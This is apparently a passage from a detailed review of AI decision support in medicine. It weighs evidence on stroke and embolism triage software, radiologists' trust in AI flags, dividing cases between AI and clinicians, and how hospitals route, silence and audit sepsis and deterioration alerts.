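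Two studies from 2026 raise another doubt, about whether prompting doctors to act is what saves time. *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system* (Karlsson, Cadeborn and colleagues, 2026) examined 970 patients who had thrombectomies in western Sweden before or after the region introduced the same Brainomix software. The adjusted median time from scan to procedure fell from 47 minutes to 35, mainly because of gains at the smaller hospitals. Yet the region did not use the product's messaging or its option to flag patients for thrombectomy. The software gave doctors faster access to images, measurements and suspected clots, which is closer to informing than to prompting.

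*CATalyze-AI* (Olive-Gadea, Rizzo and colleagues, 2026) studied 265 patients whom two local hospitals in Catalonia transferred to a specialist centre. The software sent its predictions to the stroke neurologists through Microsoft Teams. The researchers hoped that a strong prediction from a plain CT scan would let neurologists order a transfer without waiting for a second scan of the arteries. The time from arrival to ambulance request did not fall. Patients still reached the procedure about 31 minutes faster, apparently because the local hospitals scanned the arteries of many more patients (81%, up from 28%) and the specialist centre had fewer scans to repeat.

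Neither study found less disability after three months. *Non-Contrast Computed Tomography-Based Triage and Notification for Large Vessel Occlusion Stroke* reports better outcomes with another product, but it relies on a before-and-after comparison. There is good evidence that this kind of AI speeds up treatment, but its benefit to patients, though plausible, is unproven.

### Five years of orange flags

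*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examines what radiologists do once they see a flag, which studies of treatment times don't show. It uses data from a large US hospital system that introduced embolism software at eight sites between August 2019 and July 2022. The data cover 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists, including the years before the software arrived.

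When the software detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and shows a bright orange alert. The alert includes a preview of the key image, with a heat map over the suspicious area. When it detects nothing, the scan keeps its place and gets a grey marker. For 53,880 scans the researchers had both the software's output and the radiologist's diagnosis:

| | Radiologist diagnosed a clot | Radiologist found none |
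|---|---|---|
| AI flagged a clot | 8.9% | 1.7% |
| AI flagged nothing | 1.6% | 87.8% |

The average radiologist agreed with 84% of positive outputs and 97% of negative ones. The gap could arise without any distrust, because nine scans in ten show no clot and two fairly accurate readers will agree on most of those.

The small group at the bottom left of the table matters more for the argument about queues. The software did not flag about 15% of the clots that radiologists diagnosed, so patients with flagged scans could move ahead of all of these patients. Radiologists caught these clots despite the grey marker, but the table cannot show how many clots both they and the software missed.

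The queue itself seems to have made little difference. For the typical radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after the scan was already open, so the software worked more as a second reader than as a way to prioritise scans. The average time from ordering a scan to diagnosis rose from 3.57 to 3.72 hours. For patients with a clot, whom the flag was meant to help sooner, it rose from 3.23 to 3.61 hours. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiologists spent longer reviewing flagged findings.

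They see a gain in productivity, since the number of these scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4. But they acknowledge that staffing changes could also explain this, and far fewer radiologists read the scans in the later period.

The paper describes mortality as roughly unchanged. That is fair for deaths within a year, which went from 11.7% of patients to 11.8%, but deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1%, more than chance alone would explain. These are raw figures, and the later period included the Covid pandemic and a much higher share of emergency patients. They give no evidence that the software harmed anyone and only weak evidence that it was safe.

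### Learning or automation bias

Radiologists rejected 30% of the orange flags in the first year and about 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. Their disagreement with negative outputs stayed at 2–3% throughout.

One explanation is that radiologists learned from flagged patients' outcomes that the software was usually right, and stopped overruling it without good reason. The other is automation bias, meaning they gradually stopped checking. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that hospitals may encourage staff to go along with the software, because a doctor who overrules a correct flag and misses a clot could be sued.

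Learning and compliance can produce the same fall in a radiologist's rejection rate. In a hypothetical example, 88 of every 100 flags are right and 12 are wrong. In the first year the radiologist rejects 30, including all 12 wrong flags and 18 right ones. If the radiologist then learns perfectly, they reject only the 12 wrong flags in the second year, and every patient gets the correct diagnosis. If the radiologist merely becomes more compliant, rejections of both kinds might shrink in proportion, to about five wrong flags and seven right ones. The rejection rate is again 12%, but seven patients are now diagnosed with a clot they don't have and may take blood thinners for it.

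The overall diagnosis rate is also inconclusive. The software flagged about 11% of scans, so accepting another 18 in every 100 flags would add only about two diagnoses per 100 scans. The monthly diagnosis rate varied between 7% and 14%, enough to hide a change of that size.

Radiologists also differed widely from one another. Among the most sceptical, the rejection rate fell from about 65% at the start to 30% in the second year, then rose to about 50% by the fifth. This could mean that some had deferred too much and later corrected themselves. Radiologists who hovered the cursor over the software's evidence for about a quarter of alerts accepted 91% of flags. Acceptance was only 81% among those who rarely did this and those who did it most often. The first group may have been ignoring the software, and the second may have been finding its mistakes.

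Repeat scans are little help, because few patients had one within 30 days. Among the rescanned patients whose original flag the radiologist had rejected, 31% had a clot on the second scan that both the radiologist and the software recognised. Some of those clots may have been present at the first scan, but others could have formed between the two.

To tell learning from automation bias, researchers would need a diagnosis that depends on neither the software nor the radiologist who saw its flag. For example, a panel could reread a sample of flagged scans from each year without seeing the AI's output. In later years, radiologists who had learned would still reject the wrong flags, while those who had stopped checking would accept more of them.

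## The case for giving whole cases or tasks to the AI or to the clinician

Software that informs and software that prompts both rely on a clinician to combine its output with their own judgement. Supporters of role separation want to avoid that step where they can by giving whole cases or tasks to either the AI or the clinician.

Pranav Rajpurkar, who researches medical AI at Harvard, and the physician-scientist Eric Topol proposed this for radiology in a 2025 editorial. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, from the Radiological Society of North America, quotes Rajpurkar's diagnosis of the problem: "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves." The editorial suggests three arrangements:

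- **AI first:** the software does the opening part of the work, such as assembling the patient's history from the record, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
- **Doctor first:** the radiologist starts the diagnosis, and the AI drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- **Case allocation:** the software sorts cases by complexity and clarity. The AI handles some alone, radiologists handle others alone, and they share the rest.

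A hospital could vary whether AI or doctors go first. Rajpurkar and Topol imagine a trauma centre where AI reads chest X-rays first overnight, while doctors read them first when teaching trainees. Rajpurkar and Topol do not favour complete automation, and they want hospitals to run pilots that measure what happens to patients as well as accuracy and speed.

Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* quotes the editorial's description of the two parties' duties as "complementary yet separate", but the duties are more separate in some of the three arrangements than in others. A radiologist who receives an AI summary still has to decide how far to trust it, and a summary that leaves out a previous cancer can mislead as badly as a wrong diagnosis. Only case allocation removes this problem, and only for cases that one party decides alone.

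### Why better advice did not make better radiologists

The strongest evidence that people combine their own views with AI advice badly comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers paid 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from a set of 324 patients. Sometimes the radiologists saw only the image, and sometimes they also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

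The AI saw only the image, yet it was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Showing radiologists its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, although it narrowed the gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%. Clinical history, by contrast, brought their estimates 4% closer to the specialists' verdict.

The average conceals two opposite effects. Radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that a condition was absent, and worse when it was unsure. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source. In terms of log-odds, a scale on which independent pieces of evidence simply add up, the result was roughly

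final view = 0.88 × own view + 0.26 × the AI's evidence

The low second number means that radiologists underweighted the AI. Underweighting loses some of the benefit of good advice but does no harm on its own, since even a small adjustment in the right direction is an improvement.

The damage came from a second mistake, which was that radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had already seen, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose the AI gives a 30% probability for a condition that one patient in ten has. A radiologist who already thinks disease likely, having noticed the same faint shadow that the prediction is based on, should become less confident, even though 30% is above the average risk. In the experiment, predictions between 20% and 60% raised radiologists' estimates on average, when correct reasoning would have lowered them.

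Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case of possible airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, given the AI's prediction. The answer depended on the cost of missing an opacity. If a miss costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case, because a radiologist's time costs more than the errors it prevents. If a miss is very expensive, radiologists should take part in about half the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction.

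The case for separation depends on a human mistake, underweighting the AI's output, that training might reduce. The radiologists in the experiment had seen only 50 example patients with AI output before they started. At the hospitals that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, radiologists became much less likely to reject the software's flags after a year, which suggests that underweighting may fade with use, though automation bias may replace it. The AI in the experiment was an image classifier that gave only probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their conclusion applies to generative AI, which can explain itself and answer questions.

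### When GPT-4 outscored the doctors using it

An early trial of generative AI seemed to support the same conclusion. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) describe how, in late 2023, they gave 50 US doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. Graders scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

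Goh and colleagues warned against treating this as a case for autonomous diagnosis. Clinicians had already chosen and summarised the facts in each case, which is a large part of the work with a real patient. The comparison was also uneven because the researchers had carefully refined the prompt they used to test GPT-4 alone, whereas the doctors wrote their own.

Later trials have found better results for doctors working with AI. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors answered questions about how to manage patients, and those with GPT-4 scored higher. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, cite similar gains in cardiology and in written consultations between doctors and specialists. The consultation study, *First, do NOHARM* (2025), now includes a trial from April 2026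 in which 101 doctors worked with and without GPT-5.4.

Bergamaschi and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which nine primary care doctors wrote plans for 200 invented patients and then revised them after reading an AI's recommendation. The share of plans that followed published guidance rose from 50.5% to 70.0% overall, and from 30% to 60% for specialist cases. These figures probably overstate the AI's benefit, because no comparison group revised its plans without the AI, another AI graded the plans, and the scoring rewarded long, complete lists. They also cite a trial at real primary care clinics, in which AI improved treatment plans but did not significantly reduce treatment failure within 14 days.

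Access to a language model therefore no longer leaves doctors' performance unchanged. But the case for role separation depends on a different comparison, between the doctor with AI and the AI alone, and the models have improved too. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared five AI systems with doctors on 149 primary care cases. For choosing tests, the best system, Opus, scored 90.3 out of 100, the weakest 72.1 and the doctors 66.9. For initial treatment, Opus scored 86.6 and the doctors 61.2. A doctor could gain 15 points from using such a system and still do worse than the system alone, at least on cases that someone else has written up.

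### When the doctor, the AI or the pair should decide

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model mathematically when a clinician and an AI together should do better than either alone. The answer depends on how good the AI is and on information overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the clinician already has. They assume that the clinician makes one mistake, correlation neglect, which is treating overlapping evidence as independent.

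Suppose 10% of patients like the woman on the surgical ward have an infection. In the earlier example, fever was four times as common with an infection as without one, so her fever raises the probability to 31%. If the software then warns of infection because of the same fever, the probability should stay at 31%. A doctor who treats the warning as new evidence multiplies the odds by four again and wrongly arrives at 64%.

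The model itself concerns the estimation of a quantity, such as how much fluid a patient has lost. Let *k* be the strength of what everyone knows beforehand, *d* the strength of the doctor's evidence, *a* the strength of the AI's evidence, and *s* the overlap. Strength here means precision, which is one divided by the variance. The expected squared errors are

doctor alone = 1 ÷ (*k* + *d*)

AI alone = 1 ÷ (*k* + *a*)

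doctor with AI = 1 ÷ *T* + 2*sa* ÷ *T*², where *T* = *k* + *d* + *a*

The last term is the price of overlap, and it disappears when the doctor and the AI have entirely different evidence. With *k* and *d* both set to 1, three hypothetical AI systems give these errors (lower is better):

| AI's strength | Overlap | Doctor alone | AI alone | Doctor with AI | Doctor with AI, allowing for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
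| Half the doctor's | 80% | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.528 | 0.493 |
| Twice the doctor's | 20% | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.300 | 0.295 |
| Twice the doctor's | 40% | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.350 | 0.327 |

The weak AI in the top row makes the doctor worse, so the doctor should decide alone. In the middle row, the doctor and the AI do better together than either does alone. In the bottom row, the AI is as strong as in the middle row, but more of its evidence repeats what the doctor knows, so the AI should decide alone. The doctor in the final column, who discounts the repetition correctly, always gains from the AI and never does worse than the AI alone.

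In general, if the overlap is below half, even a doctor who double-counts benefits from the AI. In this example, once the overlap passes 75%, pairing them is never the best choice. Amin and colleagues conclude that as AI improves, it should eventually decide alone unless people get better at using it. They also suggest training AI to predict what clinicians miss, which would reduce the overlap.

Their work also shows how sending each patient to only a doctor or an AI can leave a diagnosis less certain. For example, a disease might affect one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI might each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them assesses a patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient has it is 6.5%. If both assess the patient using independent evidence and both flag the disease, the chance is 83.1%. A hospital that sent each patient to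 only one of them would need further tests to raise the probability above 6.5%.

The model omits clinicians' tendency to underweight AI advice, which may offset some of the double-counting. Hospitals also can't yet use the model to divide up their work, because they would first have to measure the overlap for each task.

### Divisions of labour in practice

The best evidence from patients comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to one in which AI scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Scans that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those that scored 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Radiologists also used the AI to help detect cancers. Sánchez reports that screening found 6.4 cancers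 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

The final results concern interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds after a scan that seemed clear. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. AusDoc's headline reports this as a 12% reduction, but the difference is not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial does establish that the AI arrangement is not appreciably worse, which is what it was designed to test.

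Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screening rounds. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so the benefit of the extra detection is unknown.

MASAI is good evidence for letting AI decide how much human attention a scan gets. Because a radiologist read every scan, the trial doesn't test leaving scans to AI alone. Its good results also count slightly against strict separation, since the radiologists had the kind of AI assistance that Rajpurkar and Topol distrust. In *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist*, Beger, Korchi and Agten (2026) describe a British trial in which AI replaced the second reader, with equivalent performance and 46% less human reading.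 They note that a radiologist remained accountable in both trials. Beger works for GE HealthCare, which has an interest in imaging AI, but the point about accountability does not favour selling more automation.

Sánchez describes a trial with 900 people in which an AI screened for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, and gave results without a specialist checking the images. It detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease. About 13 in every 100 people with the disease would therefore get a false all-clear. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how many of them would otherwise have seen a specialist.

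Google's guardrailed AMIE divides a consultation by task. The AI interviews the patient and prepares an assessment but may not give individual medical advice. A physician later reviews the assessment and decides. Bergamaschi and colleagues cite a randomised study of this arrangement and a later study of conversational AI in real primary care. In the later study, physicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective than the AI's, which is a reason to leave the final decision with physicians.

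Utah has let AI take over some prescribing. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that the state already allowed one company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. In October 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

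Loosening review in stages is sensible, but an early run without serious errors is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the AI made a serious error for one patient in 200, there would be a 61% chance of seeing none in the first 100 patients and an 8% chance of seeing none in the first 500. Learning this slowly may be tolerable for acne creams, but a medicine that can cause serious harm would need a much longer first stage.

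### Rare cases, accountability and unseen errors

Critics of role separation worry most about unusual patients. To pass a rare case to a doctor, the software has to detect that the case is unusual, but its training data contains few such cases. Agarwal and colleagues' method sends cases to radiologists when the AI's prediction is uncertain, so it doesn't catch cases where the AI is confident but wrong. The method also assesses one condition at a time, and an X-ray with no sign of airspace opacity can still show a broken rib.

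Supporters can reply that doctors miss rare diseases too, and that a hospital can limit the AI to a narrow task and send everything else to a person. Utah's short list of acne treatments works this way. The reply is convincing for renewals and some screening, but much less so for a patient who arrives with an unexplained fever. Limiting the AI to narrow tasks also saves less work, and it leaves clinicians with a harder mix of cases and perhaps fewer chances to keep up their skills.

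Accountability can be an argument for or against dividing cases between AI and clinicians. Beger expects radiologists to carry legal responsibility for AI-processed reports issued under their names. A doctor who signs hundreds of these a day has little control over them, which is the "liability sink" that defenders of purely informative AI fear. A clean division could be fairer because it would show who made each decision, but only if a manufacturer or hospital has agreed to take responsibility for the AI's decisions. Rajpurkar and Topol propose that independent bodies certify AI for clinical work, but certification doesn't determine who compensates a harmed patient.

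The most serious objection is that nobody may notice the AI's mistakes. When a radiologist reads every scan, disagreements reveal some of the software's errors. In Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' data, radiologists reported clots on about 860 scans where the embolism software had found none. Nobody would have looked at those scans if the software had cleared them by itself. The software was not necessarily wrong about all 860. Among these patients, some had another scan within 30 days, and neither the radiologist nor the AI found a clot on 54% of the repeat scans. Either the radiologist had been wrong the first time or the clot had dissolved.

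Hospitals could catch such errors by sending a random sample of cleared scans to radiologists who don't know what the AI decided. If misses are rare, the sample has to be large, and reading it uses up some of the time the AI saved. Breast screening has another check, because many missed cancers eventually turn up between screenings as interval cancers, but that can take two years. Without either check, a hospital that lets AI clear cases alone has no good way of knowing whether this is safe.

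### What divides the three positions

Supporters of informing, prompting and role separation disagree partly about values, but much of the dispute turns on four questions.

1. **Do prompts help patients?** If alerts speed up care without improving recovery or survival, there is little reason to accept the interruptions and false alarms.
2. **Does advice distort clinicians' judgement?** Both the case for information alone and the case for separation assume that it does, and that the harm is large enough to outweigh what good advice adds.
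3. **Can the form or timing of advice prevent that?** If doctors can combine their views with an AI's once the software presents its advice well, as the designers of the workflows in *From Tool to Teammate* hoped, separation loses much of its appeal.
4. **Who answers for errors?** A clinician who will take the blame has good reason to insist on making the decision, and a hospital can hand a case to AI responsibly only if somebody else will answer for the result.

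## How an alert is routed in a hospital

A hospital makes several choices when it sets up an alert, and a bad decision on any of them can keep even an accurate score from helping the patient. It has to choose a recipient, a channel and a backup, and decide how often to recalculate the score, how high the score must be to trigger an alert, and how long to hold back repeat alerts.

Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina have tried several ways of routing alerts, and an early one failed. In 2015 two of the hospitals built NEWS, the score a nurse can add up on paper, into their electronic records and added an alert for ward nurses. *Minimal Impact of Implemented Early Warning Score and Best Practice Alert* compares about 42,000 patients before the change with about 43,000 after it. The software issued 175,357 alerts, or roughly 480 a day if they all came in the year after launch. Nurses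 generally ignored them, and the rate of death or transfer to intensive care did not change significantly. The score was part of the problem, since at the academic hospital only 2.2% of alerts came in the 12 hours before a death or transfer.

Two later Duke systems use machine learning and send their alerts elsewhere. Sepsis Watch started in the emergency department in November 2018, and *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes it in detail. The other, a deterioration pager, has run at Duke University Hospital since May 2025.

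### Scoring, thresholds and tiers

The deterioration pager fetches new data every 20 minutes and estimates each patient's risk of getting worse in the next 12 hours. Sepsis Watch updated its risk estimates hourly but checked every five minutes for patients who already met the criteria for sepsis. Frequent scoring shortens the delay between a new reading and an alert, but it doesn't help if nobody has taken a new reading. If nurses on our surgical ward record vital signs every four hours, software that scores the woman every 15 minutes will use the same pulse and temperature 16 times in a row.

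The Sepsis Watch team based its threshold on how much work one nurse could handle, and settled on at most four high-risk alerts an hour. Clinical leaders then reviewed 50 high-risk cases, each after a 72-hour delay, to check that the threshold was sensible. On an average day the software identified about seven high-risk patients and another 14 who already met the sepsis criteria.

The alert threshold should be higher when one nurse covers a whole hospital, because a false alarm then does more harm to patients. If the hospital hires a second nurse, it should lower the threshold, which is easy to forget once the number is in the software.

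Duke Regional, a smaller hospital in the group, started running the deterioration software before setting its thresholds. According to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which builds these systems, the software logged 119 notifications in the first three months of 2026. Staff are comparing these with emergencies, transfers and deaths, and with the number of patients nurses can visit. They will then set separate thresholds for medium, high and critical risk.

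Tiers like these are useful only if each one leads to a different response. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026) reports that clinicians at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston accept that a grave warning should stop their work, but want lesser ones to interrupt them less. People on the committees that approve alerts described pressure to interrupt more, because a missed case seems worse than too many warnings. If every committee gets its own alert into the top tier, clinicians can learn little from that tier about how serious a warning is.

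### What a silence period saves and what it costs

Suppose a hospital scores 500 patients every 15 minutes. That makes 96 scores a day for each patient and 48,000 in all. If five patients stay above the threshold all day, the software records

5 × 96 = 480 high scores

A page for each would reach the nurse every three minutes, always about the same five people. With six hours of silence after each alert, a patient can set off only four a day, so the nurse receives

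5 × 4 = 20 alerts

The number of alerts falls this much only because the high scores come from so few patients. If the same 480 scores came from 100 patients who were each above the threshold for a little over an hour, the nurse would still get 100 alerts. A silence period removes repeat alerts, but it doesn't reduce the number of patients the software flags or make its flags more accurate.

Duke's pager uses the six-hour rule. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Impact Report* (2026) counts 4,517 pages about 1,815 patients at the main hospital, or about 12 a day and 2.5 per patient. The silent period was originally four hours, and the nurses who receive the pages helped lengthen it to six. They also had the software exclude patients on comfort care, whose treatment no longer aims to prevent decline.

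The silence can harm patients who get worse during it. Suppose the woman on the surgical ward sets off a page at two in the morning and the nurse finds her stable. If she deteriorates at three, the next page can't come until eight. Duke silences all notifications about the patient, so even a jump from high to critical risk wouldn't trigger a page. A hospital could let a sharp rise in the score end the silence early, though this would produce some extra alerts.

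The first version of Sepsis Watch hid a "snoozed" patient from the screen for 12 hours. The next version dropped the snooze and kept every patient visible on one of four lists: triage, screened, monitoring or treatment. This is practical because an extra name on a list doesn't interrupt anyone.

Hospitals can estimate the effect of such rules before anyone receives an alert. Capan, Hoover and colleagues applied three sets of triggering and muting rules to the same warning score, using stored records from three hospital units. The number and frequency of alerts depended on the rules.

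### The Epic sepsis model

A sepsis model from Epic, the medical records company, shows how much these settings matter. Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues published an external validation of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. Theirs was one of several that found it poor at distinguishing patients who would develop sepsis from those who would not. One likely flaw was that the model counted antibiotics as a sign of sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the score could rise when an alert was no longer useful.

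Epic issued a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had retrained the new one. The table gives the range across the four, with the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases:

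| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ranking a patient with sepsis above one without | 65–84% | 82–92% |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version is clearly better, yet in August 2025 more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old one.

Wong and colleagues also found that hospitals can't use each other's thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14 on the model's 100-point scale, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed many more patients. Timing was also a problem at Michigan, where 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria in their first hour, before they had a blood count. Epic advises against relying on the score at that stage.

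The percentages in the table count each hospital visit once, but staff can receive many alerts during one visit. When Wong and colleagues counted every score separately, only one in every 21 to 35 high scores was followed by sepsis within 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between the two ways of counting at three hospitals in the Boston area. The model's warnings were right 14.5% of the time when counted by hospital stay, but only 4% of the time when counted by individual score, which means 24 false alerts for every true one. These hospitals used Epic's general version of the model, so local retraining would probably have improved both figures.

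Tuttle and colleagues then simulated eight hours of silence after each alert. The model's chance of ranking patients correctly fell from 62% to 53%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The researchers suggest that early false alerts were muting later ones that would have come shortly before sepsis. About 14% of scores in the first two hours did cross the threshold, compared with 2–3% afterwards. The result is a reason to be wary of long silences, but the simulation leaves out what staff do after the first alert. If that alert puts a patient on a nurse's round for the next day, muting the later ones may lose very little.

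There is some evidence that patients benefit. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* reports that after one health system made Epic's model visible to clinicians, 1.21% of inpatients died, compared with an expected 1.82%. Antibiotic use was also lower than expected. But a one-third fall in deaths is a large effect to attribute to displaying a risk score. The expected figures also came from a statistical model of the previous 14 months, so any other improvement in care would make the software look more effective than it was.

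### Who should receive the alert

Bedside nurses are closest to the patient and can check within a minute whether a worrying reading is real. But these nurses already get a large share of a hospital's alarms, and they often can't start treatment themselves. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care* (Draeger, Fleischmann-Struzek and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 studies of health workers' views and found that waiting for a doctor's orders was a recurring cause of delay.

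The treating doctor can give those orders, but has often noticed the problem already. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (Hijjawi and Ssentongo, 2026) reports a survey of junior doctors at a Pennsylvania teaching hospital about a rule-based sepsis pop-up that appeared when they opened a patient's record. Of the 80 who knew the alert, 62 found it unhelpful. Among 67 who criticised the alert or the treatment tool attached to it, 75% said the alert flagged patients who plainly didn't have sepsis and 69% said it flagged patients already on treatment. Only 92 of the hospital's 673 trainees answered the survey, and annoyed doctors may have been more likely to reply. The survey dates from March 2022, four years before publication.

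"The treating doctor" can also be several people. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* describes a pop-up about drugs that may harm injured kidneys. It appeared once every 24 hours for each clinician who opened the patient's order screen, whether or not that clinician was in charge. Six clinicians could therefore each see an alert about the same patient in a day, and each might assume another would deal with it.

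Duke chose rapid response nurses for Sepsis Watch because the failure of the NEWS alert had suggested that tired ward staff were the wrong recipients. These nurses know critical illness well, and a hospital needs to train only a small group of them. They can also compare patients across the hospital, which a bedside nurse can't do. But they don't know the patient and may be at another emergency when the alert arrives. Yale New Haven's hospitals made a similar choice.

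A remote nurse can screen alerts first, as in Kaiser Permanente's programme, reading the record and discarding obvious false alarms before they reach the ward. This protects ward staff from false alarms better than any other arrangement, but the nurse can't see the patient, and every true alert needs an extra handover.

Sepsis Watch combines the two approaches. The rapid response nurse reviews the list on a tablet and phones the emergency doctor about each patient who has sepsis or is at high risk of it. A patient goes on the treatment list only after the doctor has independently confirmed the need. Before the launch, these nurses had little contact with emergency doctors, so the team spent nearly 12 hours a week for a month building the relationship. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested the model's predictions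 on patients at Summa Health in Ohio. Other hospitals can run the same test on their own patients, but they would also have to build the relationship between their nurses and emergency doctors.

Intermediaries can also weaken the message. At first, the Sepsis Watch nurse told a charge nurse about overdue treatment and relied on the charge nurse to tell the bedside nurse. The team soon had the Sepsis Watch nurse call the bedside nurse directly, because the person who had to act needed to hear it first-hand.

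### Reaching someone and getting a response

Like a passive display, a pop-up that appears when a clinician opens the record is seen only by someone who is already looking. A page avoids this problem. Duke's page gives the patient's record number, bed and risk category and the time of the prediction, but no reason for the warning. Its developers plan to add signs of what may be going wrong, so that the nurse has something to look for.

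Adding a push message to a display may help. *Implementation of an Electronic National Early Warning System to Decrease Clinical Deterioration* reports fewer resuscitations and transfers to intensive care after a hospital added an alarm and text messages to a dashboard of scores. The hospital also made the scores part of routine handovers at that time, so the messages may not have caused the reductions.

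Once an alert arrives, the hospital needs to know whether anyone has dealt with it, and a click doesn't reliably show this. The Pennsylvania pop-up let doctors open the record without acting, open a treatment tool or give a reason for not treating. Giving a reason took one more click and silenced the alert for a while, but the screen didn't show this, and 36 of the 80 trainees didn't know how to suppress the alert. Many were presumably dismissing the same alert repeatedly.

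At Duke Raleigh, another hospital in the group, the nurse responds to an alert by reviewing the record, briefly examining the patient and writing a note. If the patient is actively deteriorating, the nurse calls the rapid response team and confers with the senior doctor. If there is some cause for concern, the nurse informs the doctor on call and the bedside nurse. Either way, the patient stays on the nurse's round for the next 24 hours.

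If nobody answers a page, escalation sends it to someone else. For example, it might go to a second nurse after 10 minutes and to a doctor after 20. This matters most when a silence period starts as soon as the page goes out, as it does under the Duke rule. Without a backup, a nurse who misses one page may not get another for six hours. A second nurse would catch most missed pages, but not when both nurses are at the same cardiac arrest.

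Escalating unanswered alerts to a second, more senior nurse is practical only when there are few alerts. With 12 pages a day and one in ten missed, the second nurse gets about one extra page a day. With 480 alerts a day and nine in ten ignored, the second nurse would get 432 and have the same alert fatigue as the first.

After the doctor agrees to treat, Sepsis Watch also starts timers for the tests and treatments due within three and six hours, and the rapid response team follows up on any that are missing, according to Duke Health. Before the programme, only 51% of emergency patients with sepsis had antibiotics and both recommended blood tests within three hours.

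### Auditing alerts and counting overrides

An audit should show whether the earlier choices work, but many hospitals don't do one. In CDC's *Hospital Sepsis Management and Practices*, a survey of 5,430 US hospitals for 2025, 93% had a standard process for sepsis screening, while 42% assessed the use and effects of their sepsis tools. Sepsis Watch's committee received weekly reports on how many patients appeared, how long they waited for a nurse's review, and how many got each treatment on time.

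Audits can also find alerts that go to the wrong person. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that prompted doctors to verify a new patient's medicines. It appeared if a doctor opened the medicine list before the pharmacist had finished an earlier step, so doctors were right to override it.

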